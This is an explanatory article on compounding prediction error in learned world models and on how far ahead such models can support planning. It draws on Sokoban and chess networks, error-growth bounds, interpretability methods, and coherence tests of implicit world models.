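# Compounding model error and how far ahead a learned world model can support planning

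## World models, lookahead and what depth means

A world model, or dynamics model, predicts the next state of an agent's surroundings from the current state and an action. It may be separate software or implicit in the weights of a neural network. It lets the agent try out actions in simulation before taking them, and much planning in robotics, control engineering and game-playing programs relies on this. But learned world models make mistakes, and because each simulated step starts from the result of the last, a small early mistake can distort everything after it. Beyond some number of steps, the simulation becomes too unreliable to help the agent choose its next action. This limit matters to engineers who build planners. Researchers now also ask where it lies in networks that contain no planning program but seem to have learned to look ahead, such as the chess network of Leela Chess Zero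 and an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid, and a box moves only if the square beyond it is free. Suppose a box stands at the left end of a row, its target is four squares to the right, and a second box stands in the way, two squares to the right. An agent simulates four pushes to the right. The model correctly predicts that the first push moves the box one square. At the second push, it omits the blocking box and predicts that the first box moves onto that square. It then predicts the remaining pushes as if the row were empty, so the simulation ends with the box on its target, although in the real puzzle the box would have moved only one square.

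The agent has run a rollout, a simulated sequence in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. Only one of the four predictions was wrong. A box on square 2 with free squares ahead really does move to square 3 and then to square 4, so the model's one-step error, the error of a single prediction made from a true state, could be zero for pushes of that kind. But the last two predictions are useless because they start from a state that never occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the compounding-error problem. A similar failure occurred in practice when *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave a Sokoban agent a clearly flawed world model. Errors accumulated along the agent's rollouts until sprites, the small images on the grid, went missing or appeared twice.

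People also use the term "world model" more loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes models used mainly to understand the present situation from models used mainly to predict how it will change. A network with an accurate internal map of where the boxes are has a representation of the state, but it has a world model in the sense needed here only if it can also predict what a push will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction.

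An agent can also act without simulating anything. A policy network maps a state directly to probabilities over actions. Given a picture of the grid, for example, it might output 70 per cent for "right". Such a network may still capture something of how the world changes, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, but its design does not require an explicit prediction. A value function estimates how good a state is, so it can replace the rest of a rollout. After two simulated pushes, the agent can stop and score the position it has reached. That score may also be wrong, but it does not depend on two more predictions.

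Lookahead means using information about future states or actions to choose the present action. The four simulated pushes are lookahead along one possible future. Search is lookahead that generates several possible futures, compares them and selects one. In the example, a searching agent would also consider walking round and clearing the second box out of the row. This helps when the model is accurate, but the faulty model makes the four-push plan look shorter than the detour, so the agent picks the plan that depends on the model's mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation and warns that it can get worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

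Replanning partly remedies this. As Zhu describes it, the agent typically plans *H* steps ahead, executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. After one real push, the agent sees the blocking box again and plans from the real state. But replanning cannot undo the push, and in Sokoban a single push can make a level unsolvable.

### Three things called depth

Writers on planning and on neural networks use "depth" for at least three quantities, and a claim about one may imply nothing about the others.

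The planning horizon is the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts, and it is set by hand. The planners compared in *HaM-World* (2026) simulate few steps. TD-MPC2 simulates 3 in its official configuration, and HaM-World itself simulates 6. DreamerV3, also in the comparison, simulates 15 steps in its official configuration, but only during training. It acts using a learned policy, so its planning horizon is zero.

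The readout distance is the furthest ahead that a researcher can recover a network's future actions from its activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a distance of about 50 steps for the Sokoban agent. For Leela, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds traces of future moves up to the seventh, near the network's limit. In these chess studies, a move is one player's turn, also called a ply or half-move.

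Serial depth is the amount of computation that has to happen in sequence, usually counted in layers. The Leela network that researchers have studied has 15 layers. The Sokoban agent has a recurrent core, which carries its activations from one step to the next. At each step it applies three layers three times, for nine layers in sequence. Layers are a rough unit, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) instead counts operations along the longest path. It gives a toy network with two hidden layers of four neurons a depth of at most nine.

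The agent can have a readable plan 50 steps long with only nine layers of computation per step because it does not have to build the plan all at once. Its recurrent core can keep a partial plan and extend it at the next step. Researchers can also give it thinking steps by showing it the same observation again before it acts. Six thinking steps add 54 layers of sequential computation.

Lookahead depth, the number of future steps that influence the present choice, is what matters for decisions, and none of the three is quite the same thing. A planner may simulate ten steps but not use the last five. A network may hold a readable plan for the fourth push that doesn't affect the first. It may also have recognised a familiar arrangement of boxes and recalled the whole sequence without simulating any of it. A long readout distance is therefore evidence of deep lookahead, but it needs to be checked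 by other means.

Depth also differs from breadth, the number of alternatives an agent compares. With four directions to choose from, four steps allow 4⁴ = 256 action sequences, and a planner that expands all of them as a tree makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 predictions. If it used those 340 predictions on one line, it would reach 340 steps ahead. Evidence that an agent looks ahead does not show that it compares alternatives. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for search in the Sokoban agent and concluded, with low confidence, that it does none.

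"Leela" can mean either a chess engine or the network inside it. The engine runs Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and calls the network at each new position for move probabilities and a value. Jenner and colleagues ran only the policy network, once per position, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Any lookahead in that setting is internal, meaning that it happens within the network's activations. The network doesn't keep an explicit record of lines tried, as a search program does, so researchers have to infer from its activations what it computed.

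### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In the Sokoban example, they would record the activations at each square, label each square with the direction in which a box later leaves it, and fit a linear function that predicts the labels from the activations. If the probe does well on new levels, the information can be decoded from the activations. A flexible enough probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network, so careful studies also train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, or on scrambled labels, as a baseline.

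Even a sound probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the Sokoban agent, one of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes predicts which way the player will walk from each square, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 72 out of 100. When they edited the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, the agent followed the edit about 7 per cent of the time. Probes can also miss information that a network uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a plan is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image networks that count objects, probes recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although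 swapping those activations changes the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the network on two similar inputs, save an activation from one run, insert it into the other and measure how much the output changes. In the row-of-squares example, the clean input includes the blocking box and the corrupted input leaves it out. If inserting an activation from the corrupted run makes the network push right in the clean puzzle, that activation carried information the network needed. To find lookahead, researchers look for large effects at places that only a later move involves. Jenner and colleagues do this with chess positions that differ in a small detail, checking the squares where pieces land along the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

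Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can do the job alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Patching also detects only what differs between the two inputs. Here the only difference is the blocking box, so the experiment can't show how the network finds the target.

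Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers overwrite an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and see what goes wrong. Jenner and colleagues zero single attention weights, which govern how much one square's activations draw on another's. A large effect shows that the network relied on the component for something, though not necessarily for planning. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) cautions that zeros typically put a network in a state that never occurred in training, so part of the damage may be an artefact. A small effect is also ambiguous, because backup components can take over. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows for an idealised model that redundancy can make patching and ablation give conflicting results, since patching any one of several components flips the decision but removing any one of them does not.

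The Sokoban study combines these standards in its definition of a causally represented plan. A simple probe must extract the agent's future actions from its activations, and changing those activations must change its actions in the way the probe indicates. A plan that meets both conditions also counts as lookahead.

### The model-error explanation

One proposal, the model-error explanation, is that a network's learned internal lookahead stays short because errors in its world model compound, making longer simulations too inaccurate to help. Training strengthens whatever improves the network's choices. If simulated states are mostly wrong after five steps, using the sixth doesn't improve those choices, so training doesn't strengthen its use.

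Something like this happens in agents with a separate world model. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that its Sokoban agent performed about as well with a flawed model as with a more accurate one, and infers that the agent can learn to ignore the later part of a rollout while still using the early predictions. It is much harder to tell whether the same process limits a network whose world model is implicit. The main alternative explanations are that the network has too few sequential layers, that training gives it only a weak signal about distant steps, and that heuristics work well enough without deeper lookahead.

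The explanation makes three predictions. One is that lookahead depth should grow as the world model becomes more accurate over the states that a long rollout visits. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a single task and found that choosing the version with the lowest one-step error would have selected the worst planner, although differences in how much context the versions received may account for this.

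A correlation between depth and accuracy would not be enough evidence either. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue a sufficiently varied set of goals, each a chain of up to *n* subgoals, and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, then its policy determines a model of the environment. For small δ and large *n*, the error in that model's transition probabilities shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. An agent that becomes competent at long tasks therefore also has an accurate model, even if something other than model error had been limiting it. The theorem covers agents that accept many different goals, which a chess network does not, but the same problem applies there. A convincing experiment would change the model's accuracy while keeping the layers and the training signal fixed.

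Model error should also not limit depth where the network represents the rules exactly. A Sokoban model that tracks every box correctly can simulate forty pushes as accurately as four. Chess and Sokoban suit this test because their rules are fixed and deterministic, but an experimenter still has to show that the network has the rules right in the positions being tested. A patchy world model, accurate for some states and actions and wrong for others, could be exact in open rows and unreliable in crowded corners. If lookahead fades at the same distance in both, something other than model error is limiting it.

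The remaining prediction is that if model error limits planning, long-range failures should be confident plans through wrong states, like the box that passes through an obstacle to its target. A probe should be able to read the later pushes in such a plan as clearly as the early ones. A network with too few layers would be more likely to show no plan at all beyond a certain point. This is the least secure of the predictions, because training may already have removed simulation that did not improve performance, leaving no long-range plan even though model error was the original cause. Confident wrong plans would strongly support the model-error explanation, but their absence counts against it only where there is independent reason to think that the network was still simulating that far ahead.

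## How one-step errors grow along a simulated sequence

In the blocked row of the Sokoban example, one wrong prediction spoiled the next two. In general, how soon this happens depends on the size of the one-step error and on how later steps change existing errors. Researchers have derived laws of error growth for several kinds of state, and each law holds only under its own assumptions. Below, *H* is the number of simulated steps and *e* is the one-step error.

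### States that are either right or wrong

A predicted position in Sokoban or chess either matches the real one or doesn't. Suppose the model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, errors at different steps are independent, and a rollout never returns to the true sequence once it has left it. The probability that the rollout is still correct after *H* steps is then (1 − *e*)ᴴ. With a one-step error of 1 per cent, this probability is 90 per cent after 10 steps and 61 per cent after 50, and it drops below one half at step 69. With a one-step error of 0.1 per cent, it drops below one half at step 693.

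The formula can also be solved for the per-step error rate. A rollout has an even chance of being wrong by the seventh step if the model errs on about 9.4 per cent of steps, and by the fiftieth if it errs on 1.4 per cent. So if this kind of compounding error is why the traces of lookahead in Leela fade by about the seventh ply, the network's implicit model of chess must be fairly bad, wrong on about one ply in eleven. This is only a rough estimate of the error required, because an even chance is an arbitrary threshold and a network need not simulate one ply at a time.

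### The simulation lemma

Many environments are partly random, so a model has to predict a probability distribution over next states. A common measure of its error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and predicted distributions assign to any event. If this distance is at most *e* for every state and action, then after *H* steps the distance between the true and predicted state distributions is at most *He* or 1, whichever is smaller.

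*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that choose between candidate programs, proves that the simulated and true state distributions differ by at most *He* after *H* steps, where *e* is the most the model's transition probabilities can differ from the true ones. Both sequences start from the same state, and each step adds at most *e* of disagreement. Disagreement from earlier steps carries over but doesn't grow, because applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions can't push them further apart. The proof does not need the errors to be independent.

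The same reasoning limits the model's error in estimating a plan's value. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. After *t* steps the two distributions differ by at most *te*, so the expected rewards also differ by at most *te*. Summing these bounds from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H* − 1 gives *e* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2. This is the finite-horizon form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. (They measure the model's error in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their formula divides by 4.) At a one-step error of 1 per cent, the value of a 10-step plan can be off by 0.45 out of a possible 10, while that of a 50-step plan can be off by 12.25 out of a possible 50, about 27 times as much.

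Many planners multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay instead of using a fixed horizon. Their effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the value error also grows with the square of this horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

For long rollouts the lemma is too pessimistic, because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the true and predicted distributions agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of it, so after *H* steps the overlap is at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ. This matches the survival formula, but it is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't require errors to be independent. The value error is therefore at most *H* − (1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ)/*e*. For 200 steps at a 1 per cent error, the lemma limits the value error to 199 out of 200, while the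 new bound limits it to 113.

No general bound can be tighter than this one. Lobel and Parr construct a world in which one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model in which that state has probability *e* per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The model's error in the first state's value exactly equals their bound.

All this concerns a single fixed plan or policy. A planner that picks whichever plan scores best in the model can lose twice as much, because the model's value for the chosen plan may be too high and its value for the truly best plan too low. Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily reduce that loss. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) analyses a planner that simulates *h* steps and uses stored values beyond them. Errors in the value updates do less harm as *h* increases, since the planner relies on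 fewer stored values. The loss from model error grows with *H*(*H* − 1) but doesn't depend on *h*, because the planner also uses the faulty model to compute the stored values. This is one reason the best planning depth depends on whether the model or the value function is worse.

### States that can be slightly wrong

A prediction of a robot's state is rarely exactly right, so its error is measured as a distance. Let *e* be the largest possible error in one prediction, and let *L* be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most *L* and adds at most *e*. After *H* steps the error is at most *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹), which equals *e*(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1), or *He* if *L* is 1. *L* is called a Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman,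 2018) showed that it is central to multi-step prediction error.

With *e* = 0.01, the largest possible error depends heavily on *L*:

| Stretch factor *L* | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 455 |

If a distance of 1 spans the whole range of the state, a 20-step rollout at *L* = 1.2 may contain no useful information. At *L* = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that values of *L* above 1 are normal in chaotic systems and wherever a robot handles objects. For example, a gripper that closes a few millimetres to one side may miss the cup.

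The factor *L* can describe either the real system or the learned model, and the choice changes where the model has to be accurate. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) takes *L* from the real system, so its argument requires small errors at the predicted states, some of which may never occur in reality or in the training data. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) takes *L* from the learned model, and its proof uses the model's error only at the true states, which is where engineers normally measure one-step error. But a low measured error is then not enough to make long rollouts reliable, because a learned network may enlarge differences that the real system would shrink.

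In either version, *L* is a worst case, so a single sensitive spot can set it for the whole rollout. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) cautions that the constants in its own version of the bound are conditions on particular rollouts, not measured properties of its models. Errors in continuous states also have a direction. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives an exact formula for a model with linear dynamics, in which the final error is the sum of the one-step errors, each transformed by the later model steps. An overshoot at one step can cancel an undershoot at another, so the error may shrink as the rollout gets longer.

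### Why a patchy model has no single safe depth

These formulas use one value of *e* for every step. Suppose instead that a Sokoban model predicts 99.9 per cent of steps correctly in open rooms but only 80 per cent in crowded corners. The probability that it predicts every step of a 50-step plan correctly is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95 per cent, if the plan stays in open rooms. If five of the steps are in a crowded corner, the probability falls to 0.999⁴⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 31 per cent.

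If rollouts must be at least 90 per cent reliable, a plan in the open can run for up to 105 steps, but even one step is too many for a plan that starts in the corner. A fixed limit of ten steps would stop the open plan far too early and leave the corner plan with only a one-in-three chance of being correct.

Average accuracy does not show where a model is unreliable. If one test position in a hundred lies in a crowded corner, the model scores 99.7 per cent on the test, but neither plan has the 86 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps that this score implies. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites a method called MACURA as a challenge to the assumption that a model is equally accurate everywhere. It also warns that shortening rollouts does not make a plan safe, because the decision may have consequences beyond the last reliable step.

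### When errors do not compound

Errors die away when the dynamics contract, meaning that *L* is below 1. Two marbles released at slightly different points in a bowl both end up at the bottom, so a model that misjudges the starting point still gets the end right. For planners that discount future rewards, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound on value error that grows in proportion to the effective horizon, rather than its square, when the dynamics contract.

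In a grid game, later steps can also sometimes correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a model places the Sokoban player one square too far left in an empty corridor. If the player then walks right until a wall stops it, the predicted and true positions match again. The survival formula still counts this rollout as lost, because it assumes no recovery. A misplaced box is harder to recover from, since the player can't pull it back.

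Other errors persist but don't change the decision. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent still chooses correctly if its model's value estimates are all within some margin of the true values and the best option leads the second best by more than twice that margin. For example, a wrong floor colour is harmless as long as nothing later in the rollout depends on it.

Irrelevant details can still cause harm during training, because a model with limited capacity may fit them and predict the relevant details less accurately. Lee and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two options, each of which produces one success signal and ten irrelevant signals. The first option succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and its irrelevant signals are on 10 per cent of the time. The second succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and its irrelevant signals are on 90 per cent of the time. If the model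 has to use one rate for all eleven of an option's signals, the best fit is about 16 per cent for the first option and 85 per cent for the second, so the agent always picks the second, even though it succeeds less often. The model is too simple to be realistic, but it shows how a better fit to the data as a whole can lead to a worse decision.

Replanning from fresh observations stops errors from building up over a whole task. With *L* = 1.2 and *e* = 0.01, an agent that observes its surroundings accurately every five steps never acts on a state that is off by more than 0.074, whereas a 20-step rollout could be off by 1.9. But if the agent simulates 20 steps each time it plans, the last steps of every plan are as unreliable as before, and they may affect which action the agent takes next.

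### Predicting several steps at once

A more direct remedy is a model that never receives its own output. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained one function to predict the state after one action, another to predict the state after two, and so on up to *H*. Each function takes the real starting state and the whole sequence of actions so far. During a rollout, the agent uses an intermediate prediction only to choose its next action. A wrong prediction can still lead to a wrong action, but the model never predicts from a state that doesn't exist.

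Asadi and colleagues compared the resulting bounds on value error. The main term is proportional to *H*(*H* − 1)/2 for an ordinary one-step model and to *H* − 1 for the multi-step model. For 8-step rollouts, the longest they used to train agents, these factors are 28 and 7. A second, typically smaller term reflects the difficulty of learning from longer action sequences and grows with *H*(*H* − 1)/2 for both models. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, agents using the multi-step model did at least as well as those using the one-step model, averaged over 100 runs.

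Direct prediction requires training *H* functions instead of one, so training the model takes *H* times the computation. Rollouts take the same amount of computation as with a one-step model, and the total running time less than doubled. Data may be a bigger obstacle. With four directions to choose from, eight steps allow 65,536 action sequences, and the eighth function has to cover all of them from the examples it gets. *Beyond Myopic World Models* concludes that direct prediction moves the difficulty of long horizons without removing it, since the link between a starting state and a later outcome can become harder to learn as the time between them grows. Direct prediction has the better bound only if its error grows more slowly than a rollout's, which is most likely where *L* is above 1.

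A newer variant uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, to predict a whole sequence of future states at once. The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such a model with one-step models rolled out for one to five steps. It reports smaller compounding errors for the diffusion model and infers that these errors badly degrade longer rollouts of the one-step models.

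### What measurements show

The growth laws give upper limits, so only measurement can show how fast errors grow in practice. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict simulated linear systems whose stability they could set with one number, the eigenvalue. Disturbances eventually die out if the eigenvalue is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For stable systems, the prediction error soon settled at a steady level. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and beyond 1 the error diverged so fast that computing it became impractical.

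Other likely causes mattered less. Adding random noise lowered the best accuracy a model could reach but didn't make rollouts diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 didn't change how fast errors grew, as long as the researchers limited how strongly the variables affected one another. Changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data made little difference on these linear systems. On simulated robots, the type of model did matter, but the ranking of types varied between robots. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of long-range error.

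In most of the stable systems, the error levelled off only when the predictions were already useless for control. On the linear systems, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks. The experiment also shows how loose the bound based on *L* can be. The variables in these systems affect one another, so a single step can enlarge a difference even when the eigenvalue is well below 1. The bound then allows explosive growth, although the enlargement is temporary and the measured error levels off.

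More recent work attributes more of the error growth to the model itself. *SmallWorlds* (2025) ran four world models on the same simple physical tasks. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low error over short rollouts, but its error then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less with length. *SmallWorlds* attributes this growth to MoSim predicting each state only from the previous one. It suggests that the other models gradually lose information about the particular rollout and fall back on general knowledge of the dynamics. If so, their flatter error curves reflect forgetting more than lasting accuracy. Error also depended on the physical system, falling in the later steps of a task where a spinning object comes to rest.

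*LeHami* (2026) found that the kind of error that builds up differs from system to system. On a pendulum that loses no energy, 98 per cent of a baseline model's error after 30 steps came from lost correlation with the true motion. Its predicted swings were about the right size but came at the wrong times. On a mass attached to a spring, two models predicted the timing well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, but their predicted swings were too small, which accounted for 79 and 83 per cent of their error in position. Undersized swings accounted for only 5 per cent of the error of the LeHami model, which builds in a constraint from the physics of energy-conserving motion. Even if two models had the same overall score, a timing error would cause a planner to fail if it had to catch the pendulum at the right moment, while a size error would cause it to fail if it needed to know how far the spring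 will stretch.

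## Where learned world models are accurate and where they are not

When a world model is implicit in a network's weights, it is harder to find the states in which the model fails, because the network outputs no predicted state to compare with the real one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed tests that need only the network's ordinary outputs. The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street maps.

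### Two tests of coherence

The simplest check is whether the network's next move is legal, but a model can pass it almost every time without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

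The check fails because two different states can allow the same moves for many steps before a difference appears. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, so that some continuations are legal after one and illegal after the other. It measures recall, the share of these real differences that appear in the network's predictions, and precision, the share of differences in its predictions that are real. Since a network gives every move at least a tiny probability, they count a continuation as allowed only if each of its moves has a probability above 1 per cent.

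### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with slightly altered street lengths ("noisy" routes), and a third on random walks.

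All three chose a legal next turn almost 100 per cent of the time. The first also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination. The coherence tests gave a different picture, as did a test with detours, in which the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal routes when 10% of turns are detours |
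|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Replacing just one turn in a hundred with a detour cut the first network's share of legal routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-walk network still produced legal routes 74 per cent of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map of the city was incoherent and that its mistakes were not just occasional slips.

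Similarly, an Othello network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately when detours took it off its usual lines of play, while one trained on synthetic games did well. The networks trained on expert games and shortest routes probably had patchier models because those games and routes visit a narrow range of states.

### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The activations also encoded the streets. Probes trained to predict where each legal turn leads gave the right next intersection 89 per cent of the time, at intersections left out of their training.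 The network also used this map. In one experiment, the researchers edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the network then usually produced the turn that was correct from the new position.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of training states but 5.4 per cent of states in a test with distant destinations.

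The low compression score has a similar explanation. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the network into unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though they could still almost always read the starting intersection.

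Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Success under forced detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so a weak position signal explains part of the problem but probably not all of it.

Many of the taxi network's position errors do no harm. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network tends to group together intersections with the same legal moves, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the true one. The network can also use its record of recent positions to recover the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues credit *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with evidence that networks tend to group states by their legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduced a different test, which repeatedly fits a network to small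 artificial datasets and checks whether the functions it learns are consistent with the states of the true world.

The original conclusion is much better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17 per cent from the noisy one, and their street probes were right 24 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. Vafa and colleagues' position probe had scored above 90 per cent on both networks, but that was an average over all examples, and they used a different decoder. Varied training data made the largest difference, but the training objective also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.65 for an ordinary transformer trained on taxi rides and 0.71 for one that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

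### Chess networks under attack

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for weaknesses in chess networks by playing against them. They trained 24 transformers on lists of moves, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The transformers trained on the largest sets predicted legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of test cases. The opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

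None of the networks was reliable. Against an adversarial opponent, the one trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-move prediction made an illegal move in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. If its errors were independent and occurred on 0.25 per cent of moves, only 16 per cent of 70-reply runs would include an illegal move. Because the opponent was trying to cause errors, its success rate doesn't show how often normal play would reach positions where the network fails, but it does show that legal moves can reach them from most openings.

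A similar network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in just under 40 per cent of games. But when each game began with 60 random moves, 30 by each side, the failure rate rose to 86 per cent. Even against an opponent playing at random, the network then made an illegal move in half the games, up from 11 per cent. Good players rarely reach such positions, so training on their games does little to teach a network the rules there. MuZero, a program that plans with a separate learned model, has a related weakness on moves its own policy rarely plays.

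As in the taxi network, the information was often present when the prediction failed. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from the last layer. Under one type of attack on the networks with the most training data, only 2 to 19 per cent of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe recovered. Adding the probe to the training objective made almost no difference to reliability. They conclude that the readable board has little causal role in choosing moves, although a probe on the last layer could miss a board representation that earlier layers use.

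These results apply only partly to Leela. Its network receives the current position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It would still have to track any future positions it simulates.

### From competence to an accurate model

Another approach infers what an agent must know from what it can do. Richens and colleagues take this approach in their theorem on agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent observes the whole state.

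The goal depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in a chain, which is not the same as lookahead depth. "Reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a goal depth of 2, even if the kitchen is 200 steps away. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The failure rate δ, or regret, is measured relative to the best agent. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

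The proof shows how to estimate transition probabilities solely from an agent's choices between carefully designed alternatives. Suppose a robot stands on a slippery square, where the action "forward" works with probability 0.7. The experimenter asks it to try the action ten times, returning to the square after each attempt. The robot can succeed by moving forward either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. When *r* = 6, "more than six" is more likely, at 65 per cent, but when *r* = 7, "at most seven" is more likely, at 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches goals when *r* reaches seven, which points to a probability of about 7/10.

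An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, the robot is allowed to bet on "more than seven", which has a 38 per cent chance, and may not switch until eight. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.069 at depth 100 and 0.034 at depth 400, so halving it takes about four times the depth. The permitted error is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For *P* = 0.01 at depth 100, it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing how likely the event is.

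A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their first action. Even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of the transition probabilities through its choices. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that action may be the same whether it works 30 or 90 per cent of the time.

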